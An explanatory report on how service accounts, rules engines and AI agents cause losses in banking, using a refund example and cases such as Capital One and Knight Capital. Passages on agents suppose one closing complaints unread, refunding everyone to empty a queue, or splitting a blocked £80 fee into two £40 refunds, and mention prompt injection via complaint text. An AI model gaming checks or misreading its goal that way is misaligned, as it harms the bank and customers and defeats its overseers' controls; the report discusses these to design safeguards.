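# Risk from over-permissioned accounts, rules engines and goal-interpreting AI agents in financial systems

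## How do service accounts, rules engines and AI agents differ?

Banks, insurers and other financial firms let software move money and change records without a person approving each step. They usually do this with service accounts, rules engines and, more recently, AI agents. A service account is an identity that a program uses to log in to other systems. A rules engine is software that applies conditions and actions written in advance, such as "if the fee is under £50, refund it". An AI agent is given a goal and uses an AI model to choose its own steps and tools to reach it. Each can lose a bank money, and the losses may look the same in the books, as credits that should not have been issued. But the losses arise in different ways, so a control that prevents one may not prevent another.

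AI agents are newer to finance than service accounts and rules engines. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes insurers gradually replacing or supplementing rule-based systems with AI, while banks remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the front office. In one of the report's examples, a firm tests a few agents on simple operational tasks and keeps them away from financial accounts and customers. An agent that pays refunds does more than that firm allows, but the Board already lists controls for agents that handle customers' funds.

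### One refund, from complaint to reconciliation

In this invented example, a bank refunds disputed fees. A customer sees a £35 late-payment charge, thinks it is wrong and complains through the bank's app. The complaints system then opens a case, which is the request, containing the customer's number, the fee, the date and the message.

The next step is to decide whether to refund the fee, and the bank's rule is to refund any disputed fee under £50. The rules engine checks that the customer disputes the fee and that the fee is £35, then returns "refund" without anyone reading the message. If the fee had been £80, the case would have gone to a member of staff.

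Then a program posts the refund by instructing the ledger to move £35 from the bank's fee income to the customer's account. The ledger accepts instructions only from identities it recognises, so the program logs in with a service account. This service account can post credits to any customer's account at the bank, and its permissions don't limit those credits to refunds.

At the end of each day, a separate process compares the refunds approved with the credits posted and lists any mismatches. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of guidelines from the international committee of bank supervisors, includes regular reconciliation of this kind among the traditional internal controls that banks should have. Reconciliation works well for catching a credit that nobody approved, but not for catching a refund that the rule approved wrongly, because the approval and the credit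 will match exactly.

The bank also has a backlog of complaints that the rule could not settle because they involved larger fees, muddled messages or several grievances in one letter. A manager gives an AI agent access to the case files and tells it to clear the backlog by Friday. The agent opens and reads a case. It may then look up the account history, search the bank's policies, use the rules engine to check whether a refund is due, use the posting program to pay it, write to the customer and close the case. Each request the agent makes to another program is a tool call.

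Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe how agentic systems generally work in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agentic system takes in instructions, uses them to gather further context from other sources, processes what it finds and may then act. It can repeat this cycle many times before it finishes. The bank decided in advance which two facts the rule would use, whereas the facts the agent uses depend partly on what it chooses to fetch.

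### Identity, permission and the division of work

Much of the vocabulary for controlling such a process is half a century old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Here, "identity" means a principal in this sense. Authenticating a requester means verifying its identity, and a credential is the proof it offers, such as a password or, for a program, more often a digital key. A permission allows one particular form of access, so permission to read a ledger is different from permission to write to it.

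Accountability is weaker when several programs share an identity. If the refund program and the agent log in to the ledger with the same service account, the ledger's log shows one name for both. After an improper credit, investigators can see which account posted it but may not know which program requested it.

The service account also has standing access, meaning its permissions stay in force even when nothing is using them. The refund program, or anyone who has copied the account's key, can use it to post a credit at any time, even when no refund is pending.

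This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which comes from the same 1975 paper. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reproduces the relevant page for a university course in computer security. Under the principle, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to that page, the main purpose is to limit the damage from accident or error, and a second benefit is having fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. The refund program needs to credit small sums to customers with an open fee dispute, but its service account can credit anybody. The account is over-permissioned because it may do more than the task needs.

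Least privilege assumes that somebody can write down what the job requires. For the refund program, this takes an afternoon. It is much harder for an agent clearing a backlog, since one complaint may require last year's statements and the next a call to the card system. Booth and colleagues asked the industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, what actions an agent will need. The NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the paper, has since published a summary of the replies and is still taking comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is its abbreviation for "super intelligence").

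Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that the old principle still works if it is applied to each task separately. In their design, a new agent handles each task, receives only the data that task needs and is removed afterwards. Any extra permission expires as soon as the action that required it is finished. The bank would therefore use a separate, short-lived agent for each complaint instead of one agent with access to the whole backlog. They report mainly privacy benefits, so it is less clear how much the design would help with payments.

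Segregation of duties addresses a weakness that narrow permissions don't fix, which is that anyone who holds every permission in a process can complete it alone. David Clark and David Wilson made the commercial case for it in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems chiefly guard secrets, whereas businesses worry more about fraud and error and had long dealt with both by splitting a transaction into parts and giving each part to a different person. The page that Levchenko reproduces describes a similar idea, a lock with two keys. Once different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Bank supervisors also expect duties to be divided among staff. The Basel Committee warns that losses and errors may stay hidden when one person or team has conflicting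 duties and no second party has to concur.

For the refund, this means that whatever approves a payment should not also post and reconcile it. The bank may have a separate program for each step, but if all three log in with one service account, anyone who controls that account can approve, post and reconcile a payment. The same problem arises if the bank gives an agent a tool for each step because each is useful for clearing complaints. The agent then holds all three duties, which the bank had deliberately kept separate.

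### Where the loss comes from

A service account exercises no judgment, so the risk it poses depends on which ledgers and amounts its permissions cover. Those permissions determine how much damage results if a thief copies the account's key or a programmer's mistake sends the ledger £3,500 instead of £35.

A rule with very modest authority can still do harm if it doesn't fit the case. Suppose a bank's rule refunds any disputed fee under £50, and the complaints system marks a fee as disputed whenever the customer ticks a box. A customer who ticks the box every month gets every small fee back, including those properly due, without any break-in or malfunction. The bank wanted to refund fees that were wrongly charged, but the rule only checks whether they are marked as disputed.

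The risk with an agent is that it may misinterpret its goal. The manager who asked for a clear backlog by Friday wanted someone to look into each complaint and settle it fairly, but an agent could also meet the request by closing every case unread, or by refunding every customer so that they stop complaining. The Financial Stability Board lists among the operational risks of agents that they may misunderstand unclear instructions and then carry out an automated task wrongly. It adds that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. A complaint can also steer the agent if it contains wording that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

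No one remedy here fixes all of these problems. Capping the service account at £50 a credit would stop the thief from taking £5,000 in one go and would block the payment with the misplaced decimal point. It would not stop the customer who ticks the box, or an agent that refunds ten thousand small fees to empty a queue. Requiring evidence before the rule pays would deal with the ticked box but not the stolen key, and it would restrain the agent only if the agent had no other way to pay. Wording the agent's goal better would not fix the problem of the stolen key or the ticked box.

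In practice, an agent usually acts through a service account and often calls a rules engine, so a bad refund can have several causes. Suppose a rule blocks the refund of an £80 fee. The agent resubmits it as two £40 fees, the rules engine approves both, and the service account posts the refunds. The agent took "clear the backlog" too literally, the rule did not check for split fees, and the account was allowed to credit amounts that matched no charge on the customer's statement.

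An agent can also write rules for a rules engine. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. Human fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though comparing two half-years cannot show how much of that fall the agent caused. This agent's interpretation of the data affects customers only through fixed rules that a person has reviewed, whereas the refund agent acts on live cases without that review.

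### Operational risk and the exposure bound

Bank supervisors class all of these losses as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* (2023), part of the international capital rules for banks, defines this as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, including fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A thief using a stolen key is an external event, and a rule applied to a case it doesn't fit is a failed process. An agent that misreads its goal could be a failed system, or a failure of the person who worded the instruction. The definition covers the loss either way, so it is useful for adding up losses but less helpful for choosing controls.

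The committee's guidelines accept that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones, while noting that they bring risks of their own. Speed is an obvious one. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy might get through a few dozen cases before a colleague notices. A program can repeat the mistake hundreds of times a minute. The exposure bound puts a ceiling on the result:

largest transaction × transactions per minute × minutes until stopped

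If the refund program can post 600 refunds a minute, each capped at £50, and staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop the program, the maximum loss is £50 × 600 × 30 = £900,000, spread over 18,000 refunds.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reasoned in the same way in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It gave the example of a faulty trading algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the fault, the algorithm has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This figure is an estimate, whereas the exposure bound is a maximum, because it uses the average order size instead of the largest possible one. It also measures the value of the orders, not the money lost. The SEC concluded that brokers must check orders before they reach the market, block those that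 exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or look erroneous, and, with limited exceptions, keep those checks under their direct and exclusive control.

The refund bank's £900,000 bound likewise holds only if something enforces each number behind it. At present only the rule enforces the £50 limit, and the service account will post any amount. A thief who bypasses the rule could exceed the bound with a single credit of £1 million. The bank needs a hard limit, a cap enforced by software that the account, the rule and the agent cannot change or override. The ledger could reject any credit above £50 from this account, for example. The bound also depends on stopping a fault within half an hour. If staff learn of faults only from the end-of-day reconciliation, a fault could run for hours at £30,000 a minute. If an agent can also send goodwill payments through another tool, that route has its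 own bound, and the bank has to add the two together.

Even a well-enforced bound covers only money going out through transactions. If an agent copies customers' account histories into the wrong letter, the leak adds nothing to the sum, and the bank cannot reverse a disclosure as it might reverse a credit. The sum also excludes fines and compensation, although supervisors count both as operational losses. It excludes much of the harm to customers too. If the agent meets the Friday deadline by closing the complaint of a customer owed £200, the customer is worse off but the sum does not change. Reversing mistaken refunds reduces the bank's loss, but it can push a customer who has already spent the money into an overdraft.

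## How does an over-permissioned service account lead to losses, and what limits them?

### How an account comes to hold too much

The refund bank's service account can credit any amount to any customer, although the refund program only pays back small fees. Probably nobody at the bank chose this. Suppose that six years ago a programmer had two weeks to launch the program and copied the permissions of an older account, which had needed to credit any customer to correct balances after a merger. The copied permissions worked the first time, so the programmer moved on. Staff can go years without noticing surplus permissions because, unlike missing ones, they don't cause errors.

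Then a second team, which reverses card fees, borrowed the account's login instead of waiting weeks for its own, and an administrator added the permissions that team needed. Two programs now stored the same key, so the bank couldn't replace it without updating both. The programmer who set up the account left, and nobody took over as its owner. When the card team moved to a new system, it stopped using the login, but the extra permissions stayed because nobody who knew about the move thought to withdraw them.

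A cloud-security consultant described a similar habit in a reader's comment on an article from the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2019). Teams say "We need this to work – we'll fix it later", give the program full administrative rights and never revoke them. The consultant reported overly broad permissions at about 70% of clients, but this is one anonymous person's impression, and companies that hire a security consultant may not be typical. In the article itself, Rich Mogull, the founder of a cloud-security firm, blames a skills gap, because the people who move a company's systems to the cloud are very often software developers, who may know less about security than the job requires.

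Many of the larger surveys come from companies that sell the remedy. CyberArk, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, surveyed 2,600 security decision-makers for its 2025 Identity Security Landscape report. It reported 82 machine identities for every human one, and said that 42% of the machine identities had privileged or sensitive access. These figures cover devices and other software as well as service accounts, and they don't measure excess access, since an account that settles payments needs sensitive access to do its job. A better measure would compare the permissions each account holds with the ones it uses.

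### From a valid login to a loss

An outsider who wants to misuse the refund account needs its key, which may be in a settings file, in a backup or on a programmer's laptop. With the key, the outsider can log in, find out what the account is allowed to do and start posting credits. The ledger accepts the credits because the key is genuine and the login looks the same as the refund program's.

An insider may already have access to the service account's key. Suppose a support engineer can credit customers up to £200 under a personal login, and the ledger records the engineer's name each time. The same engineer can open the refund program's settings, copy the key and post £20,000 to a friend, and the ledger will record only the service account's name.

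A software fault can cause losses without any theft. If the ledger is slow to confirm a payment, the refund program may treat it as failed and keep resending it, so that a customer owed £35 receives that amount five times. The account's permissions limit how much such a fault can lose. If the ledger accepted only one refund for each case number, it would reject the four duplicates.

### Capital One, 2019

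In March 2019 an outsider used a program's credentials to copy personal data from Capital One, a large US bank. Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications dating back to 2005, and it included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. The intruder also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers.

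The program was a web application firewall, which filters the traffic reaching a website. Its service account was a cloud role, a set of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. Martini (2019), the FBI agent on the case, described the intrusion in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*. A mistake in the firewall's configuration let outside commands through, and the intruder used them to obtain the role's credentials. The intruder then used the credentials to list more than 700 folders in the bank's cloud storage and copy files from folders the role could read.

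How much the role could read is less certain. A source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security that the role could list the files in any folder and read all of them. Martini says only that the role gave access to "certain" folders. Amazon, whose cloud the bank was using, told a US senator that the permissions were "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. The senator was questioning Amazon about the breach, which gave it a reason to blame the bank, but its account agrees with the unnamed source's.

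A firewall has to inspect web requests and may need somewhere to store its own logs, but neither task involves reading credit card applications. Capital One told Martini that the firewall's role did not ordinarily list folders. In more than six months of the bank's logs, the role opened one of the stolen files only once, on the day the intruder copied it.

The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer. She had left the company more than two years earlier and found her victims by scanning for misconfigured systems, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on her sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). A jury convicted her in 2022. The appeal court put the damage to all her victims at $40 million or more, and CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that she must pay $40.7 million in restitution. The trial judge resentenced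 her without further prison time.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, looked at a wider set of failures. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that Capital One had not assessed the risks effectively before it moved its systems to the cloud in about 2015. It also faulted the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and the board had failed to hold managers to account for some that the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The findings do not mention the firewall's role, so the evidence that the role was over-permissioned comes from Amazon, the unnamed source and the bank's logs.

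The OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million, and the Federal Reserve ordered the bank's board to submit a plan for better risk management, according to CIO Dive. The bank also settled a customer class action for $190 million. The fine and settlement totaled $270 million, even though the government believes it recovered the data and has found no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

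A thief with payment credentials can take money directly. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and stole credentials for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. They used these to send about three dozen payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held Bangladesh's dollar reserves. The credentials may have belonged to human operators rather than a program, but the weakness is the same, because the receiving bank relied on instructions that appeared to come from its customer.

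According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) against a Philippine bank and others it accuses of helping, the thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion. That was roughly two-thirds of the reserves that Bangladesh Bank kept on average in its New York Fed account. The New York Fed sent about $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka noticed irregularities and returned $20 million, and the remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where it disappeared into casinos.

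They also made the theft hard to notice by sending the orders after business hours at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend and using software that erased files and transaction histories. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). Some people suspected that employees of Bangladesh Bank had helped, and the question has stayed open for a decade. In November 2026 the news site bdnews24.com reported that the investigation report in the Bangladeshi case had been postponed for the hundredth time.

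### Where each control breaks the chain

The earliest safeguard, before anyone steals a key, is an inventory that lists each service account, the programs that use it, what it may do and a named owner responsible for it. If the refund bank had kept one, the card team's move would have prompted the owner to withdraw the extra permissions. When an owner leaves, the bank has to name another or suspend the account. As one remedy, the OCC required Capital One's internal auditors to check that the bank's inventory of technology assets and software was complete and accurate.

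Narrow roles limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials, though they don't prevent the theft itself. Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, and the Ninth Circuit notes that she downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". This suggests that narrower permissions protected some of the other organisations, although she may not have tried to steal from all of them. She also used some of the credentials to create new servers and mine cryptocurrency on them, leaving her victims with the bill. A narrow role for the refund program should therefore exclude actions such as creating servers, as well as issuing large credits.

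Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The traditional way to shorten a key's life is rotation, which means replacing the key at set intervals and cancelling the old one. Rotating a shared key is difficult because every program that uses it must receive the new key before the old one stops working. A bank can let both keys work for a day or so while it updates the programs. Newer systems avoid much of this work by automatically issuing each program a credential that expires after minutes or hours, so a thief who finds last week's key in a backup cannot use it.

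Temporary credentials protect against a copied key, but they don't help much if an attacker controls the route a program uses to get its keys. Capital One's credentials were already temporary, according to Krebs on Security. The intruder could use the faulty firewall to request new ones. Martini records her listing the bank's folders on 22 March and again on 21 April, and her commands still worked when the bank tested them in July.

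A bank can also require one account to prepare a payment and another to release it. A thief with only the preparing account's key can queue false payments but can't release them. The accounts need separate keys, kept in separate places, and the releasing program must check each payment against information that the preparing program didn't send. For a refund, it could look up the original case and confirm that the customer, the fee and the amount match.

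That independent check matters because protecting a key is not enough if the program that holds it will sign any transaction it receives. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that they stole no keys, because Binance's own systems signed every transaction they wrote. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) also thought the attackers might have taken over the system that gives the order to release money. Binance traced the theft to a months-long intrusion that reached its wallet engineers' devices, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

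In an access review, the owner checks an account's permissions every few months and confirms or withdraws each one. This catches access that is no longer needed, but it works poorly when the reviewer sees only the name of a role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Treasury Access Incident*, an industry blog post, attributes an incident at the US Treasury to a configuration error that gave someone unintended write access to payment systems. It warns against judging access by the names of roles and groups. A reviewer at the refund bank will approve "refund-posting" but might question "may credit any customer, any amount". Someone also has to act on what reviewers find, and Capital One's board did not always make its managers do so.

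Alerts on unusual use can catch misuse once it has begun. They suit service accounts well, because a program tends to do the same few things every day. SC Media's *Cloud infrastructure IAM lessons from the Capital One breach*, an opinion piece, argues that people adapt their behaviour to changing situations but machine identities are not designed to, so any deviation could be a sign of misuse. The firewall's role deviated in this way when it listed hundreds of folders. Yet the bank discovered the theft on 19 July, nearly four months later, and only because an outsider had emailed it a tip. The public record doesn't show whether an alert went off. The OCC's criticism of how the bank dealt with alerts suggests that more alerts would not have been enough.

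An alert also depends on records that the intruder can't alter. The Bangladesh Bank thieves erased transaction histories, and Thompson deleted traces of her cryptocurrency mining from her victims' logs. The refund bank should therefore send its logs to a system where the service account can't change or delete them. The bank also needs someone on duty at weekends with authority to suspend the account, since thieves can choose when to act.

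### Why engineers resist narrow permissions

Engineers who run payment systems often object that tight permissions break those systems. If the ledger blocks a program's access halfway through a job, the program may record a refund as paid without paying it. A block just before a settlement deadline can leave a bank unable to meet its obligations. The risk is greatest with old programs, whose developers have left and whose documentation may be wrong. An outage caused by a security control also counts as an operational loss.

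A bank can record everything the account does for a few months, then write a new role containing only the permissions it used. It tests the new role against live traffic without enforcing it, noting each request the role would have refused. Staff add any missing permissions before they switch over, and keep the old role ready in case they missed something. Cloud companies offer tools for part of this work, such as Amazon's Access Advisor, which helps customers find roles that may have more permissions than they need (Krebs on Security). After the Capital One breach, Amazon promised to "redouble" its efforts to help customers grant as little access as possible (O'Gara, 2019).

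Suppose that, in three months of logs, the refund bank's program posted credits of between £4 and £49, never more than eight in a minute and always for an open dispute, and reversed no card fees. The bank can remove the permission to reverse card fees with some confidence, and it can use the logs to set limits on the amount and speed of credits.

But three months of logs may not include everything the program has to do. Suppose that every January the bank reviews its annual fees and refunds thousands of customers overnight. Logs from March to May would not show these refunds, and the new role would block them. A full year of logs would include the refunds, but not a recovery procedure that the bank uses only when a data centre fails. The account's owner therefore needs to list the rare tasks too. The bank can give each one a separate account with just-in-time access, which two people switch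 on for the task and which switches off afterwards. The bank should rehearse using these accounts, or it may discover during an emergency that one doesn't work.

Logs may also include actions the account should not have taken. If Capital One had built a new role for its firewall from the logs of March and April 2019, it would have counted the intruder's listing and copying as normal use. A badly written program may read a customer's whole record when it needs only the account number. Someone who understands the task has to check which of the logged permissions it needs before they go into the new role. Past use is an even weaker guide for AI agents, because their steps vary from one case to the next.

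Which accounts to narrow first depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked payment would do. If the refund program's new role wrongly blocks a payment, staff can post it by hand and the customer gets £35 a day late. The bank accepts that small risk to remove the program's power to credit any amount to anyone. An account that settles payments with other banks needs more testing and a faster way to restore the old permissions, though the larger sums it handles also make it more attractive to a thief.

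### What narrowing does to the exposure bound

The exposure bound shows how much each restriction on the refund account reduces the possible loss. Suppose the ledger accepts single credits of up to £1 million, the account can post 600 credits a minute, and staff discover faults only at the end-of-day reconciliation, eight hours after they begin. The table adds one restriction at a time.

| State of the account | Calculation | Exposure bound |
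|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | £1,000,000 × 600 × 480 minutes | £288 billion |
| Ledger rejects credits above £50 | £50 × 600 × 480 minutes | £14.4 million |
| An alert leads staff to stop the account within 30 minutes | £50 × 600 × 30 minutes | £900,000 |
| Ledger accepts no more than 10 credits a minute | £50 × 10 × 30 minutes | £15,000 |

The figure of £288 billion is probably more than the bank owns, so the account's permissions set no useful limit on the loss. It is not a forecast. The £50 cap helps most, and it doesn't block any of the refund program's normal payments because the program never pays more than that. The limit of ten a minute is just above the busiest minute in the logs. Both have to be hard limits in the ledger, not settings in the refund program.

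The £15,000 figure depends on staff responding within half an hour. In the Binance theft, most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to Donnelly, so a half-hour response would have come too late. If the refund bank's alert fails and the fault runs for an eight-hour day, ten £50 credits a minute add up to £240,000.

The bank can rely less on the alert if the ledger accepts only one refund for each open dispute. With 400 disputes open and no new ones arriving, the account can pay out at most 400 × £50 = £20,000, however long the fault runs. The refund account must not have permission to open disputes, because a thief could use it to open more. Customers can still open their own, so this limit is weaker against a group of customers acting together.

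The bound doesn't cover data, but a rough equivalent is the number of customers whose records the account can read. The refund program needs only the account number and disputed fee for 400 customers, so letting its account read every customer's history exposes all of those histories for no benefit.

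## How can a rules engine cause losses by doing exactly what it was told?

Narrowing the permissions of the refund bank's service account limits how much the bank can lose, but the account still posts every refund the rules engine approves. If a rule doesn't fit a case, the account pays the wrong refund while staying within its limits.

### How an engine reaches a decision

The refund bank's engine began with one rule, for disputed fees under £50. Suppose the bank has since added rules for customers who dispute a fee every month and for suspected fraud. For each case, the engine reads a few fields from the record, checks the rules in order and stops at the first match.

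| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraud team is investigating the account | Hold the case |
| 2 | The customer has had three refunds in the past 12 months | Send to staff |
| 3 | The customer disputes the fee, and it is under £50 | Refund |
| 4 | The customer disputes the fee, and it is over £50 | Send to staff |

The order matters because one case can match several rules. If the fraud team is investigating a customer who disputes a £35 fee, the case matches both the hold rule and the refund rule, and the bank wants the hold to apply. Some engines run every rule that matches, which here would both hold the case and refund the fee.

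Somebody chose the thresholds of £50 and three refunds, and they may need to be revised. The engine also depends on the fields being right, since it cannot check them.

### How written rules go wrong

The table contains a mistake. Its rules cover fees under £50 and over £50, but not a fee of exactly £50, so the engine returns no action for that amount. The case could sit in the system for weeks before the customer complains again. A last rule that sends every unmatched case to staff would fix this.

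Two sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose the bank's app fails for a day, the bank promises to refund every late fee it charged that day, and a programmer puts the refund rule at the top of the list. The engine now pays refunds to customers under fraud investigation, because it applies the refund rule before the rule that holds their payments. Testing the refund rule by itself would not have revealed the problem.

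A threshold can become outdated even if nobody changes it. The bank chose £50 when its late-payment fee was £35. If it raises the fee to £52, every late-fee dispute exceeds the threshold and goes to staff, and customers who used to get an answer in seconds wait for weeks.

Sometimes the rule stays the same but the meaning of a field changes. Suppose the app team starts marking a fee as disputed whenever a customer opens the page that explains it, to count how many customers are unhappy with their fees. The engine then refunds customers who only wanted to read about the fee. The app team didn't warn anyone because it didn't know a rule used the field.

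Old code is a risk as long as it stays in the program. Years ago, during a postal strike, the bank used a rule that automatically refunded all late fees on any account marked "S". The strike ended and the bank stopped using the mark, but nobody deleted the rule. If a new team now marks student accounts with an "S", the rule will refund every student's late fees.

Customers can also learn where the limits are. Once someone posts on a consumer forum that the bank looks closely only after three refunds in a year, some customers will dispute exactly three fees a year, whether or not the bank was right to charge them. Money launderers do the same with the $10,000 limit above which US banks must report cash transactions. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the law against money laundering, describes "funnel accounts" in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). These accounts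 often receive many deposits below that limit in one region before someone withdraws the cash in another.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a fault much like the one in the postal-strike rule cost Knight Capital, a large US broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The most detailed account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

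Knight used an order router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS included a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

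In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old feature so that "yes" would run only the new code. Knight installed the code over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

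At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after the customers' orders were complete because the part of Knight's system that recorded them as complete did not pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so its trades made prices worse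 for some other investors and better for others.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's monitoring tool relied on a person to spot a breach, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from.

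Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes" for its new purpose, but in the restored old code that setting started Power Peg, so those servers began running it too.

### TD Bank, 2008 to 2024

Knight's router kept trading when it should have stopped. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, never ran trillions of dollars of transactions through its rules engine, so the engine raised no alerts on them.

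US banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to FinCEN. Large banks look for these signs with a rules engine, which compares transactions with rules called scenarios and creates an alert when a transaction matches one. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to investigate further or file a report.

TD Bank began limiting which transactions its rules engine checked as early as 2008, according to *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charges against the bank's parent company. After about 2011, the bank excluded all domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries wages, benefits and bill payments. It also excluded most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the engine did not check 14.6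 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion, which made up 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. Many of these unchecked transactions carried little risk.

The rules also failed on transactions that did reach the engine. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone. Three years later it added Zelle to two wire-transfer rules that flagged about $10,000 received or $9,000 sent within five days. But customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so the rules would almost never match. FinCEN found that the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from them.

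In 2011 the bank switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them on again, but they stayed off until late 2022. In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing foreign wires wrongly carried the country code "US", so the rules for high-risk countries missed them. The bank thought this error might be ten years old.

Staff reported several of these gaps. In 2012 some proposed a rule for domestic ACH transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal review in 2017 recorded that the bank had no active monitoring of these transfers. Later reviews wrongly listed ACH as covered, because the engine checked the small share of ACH transfers that went abroad and nobody tested which types of transaction reached it. The gaps remained in large part because managers held the budget for this work steady while the bank grew, a policy they called a "flat cost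 paradigm".

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, partly because of the missing rules. FinCEN found that one of the cash rules the bank had switched off would have produced over 150 alerts about a single group of customers. But one launderer also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, and five employees helped another network.

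In October 2024 TD Bank became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024) reports that the bank settled with four US authorities for that amount, including $1.8 billion in the criminal case. The bank neither admitted nor denied the FinCEN findings that went beyond its guilty plea. The exposure bound would not have warned of this loss, because the monitoring engine paid out no money.

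### Testing a change before it goes live

A regression test is a set of cases with known correct answers, which a team reruns after every change. The refund bank's set should include fees of £49.99, £50 and £50.01, and a customer whom the fraud team is investigating. That last case would have exposed the conflict with the outage rule. The team also needs to rerun the tests after changes to nearby code, since Knight disabled Power Peg's counter while working on something else. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been simpler than retesting it, but the SEC concluded that a written requirement to retest in 2005 could have revealed the fault.

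Replay runs the new rules on past cases and compares the results with the decisions the bank made at the time. Suppose the refund bank wants to raise its threshold from £50 to £60. Replaying last year's 40,000 disputes might show 3,100 more automatic refunds, costing about £170,000, and staff could read a sample to see whether those customers deserved the money. Replay cannot show how customers will behave once they learn about the new threshold.

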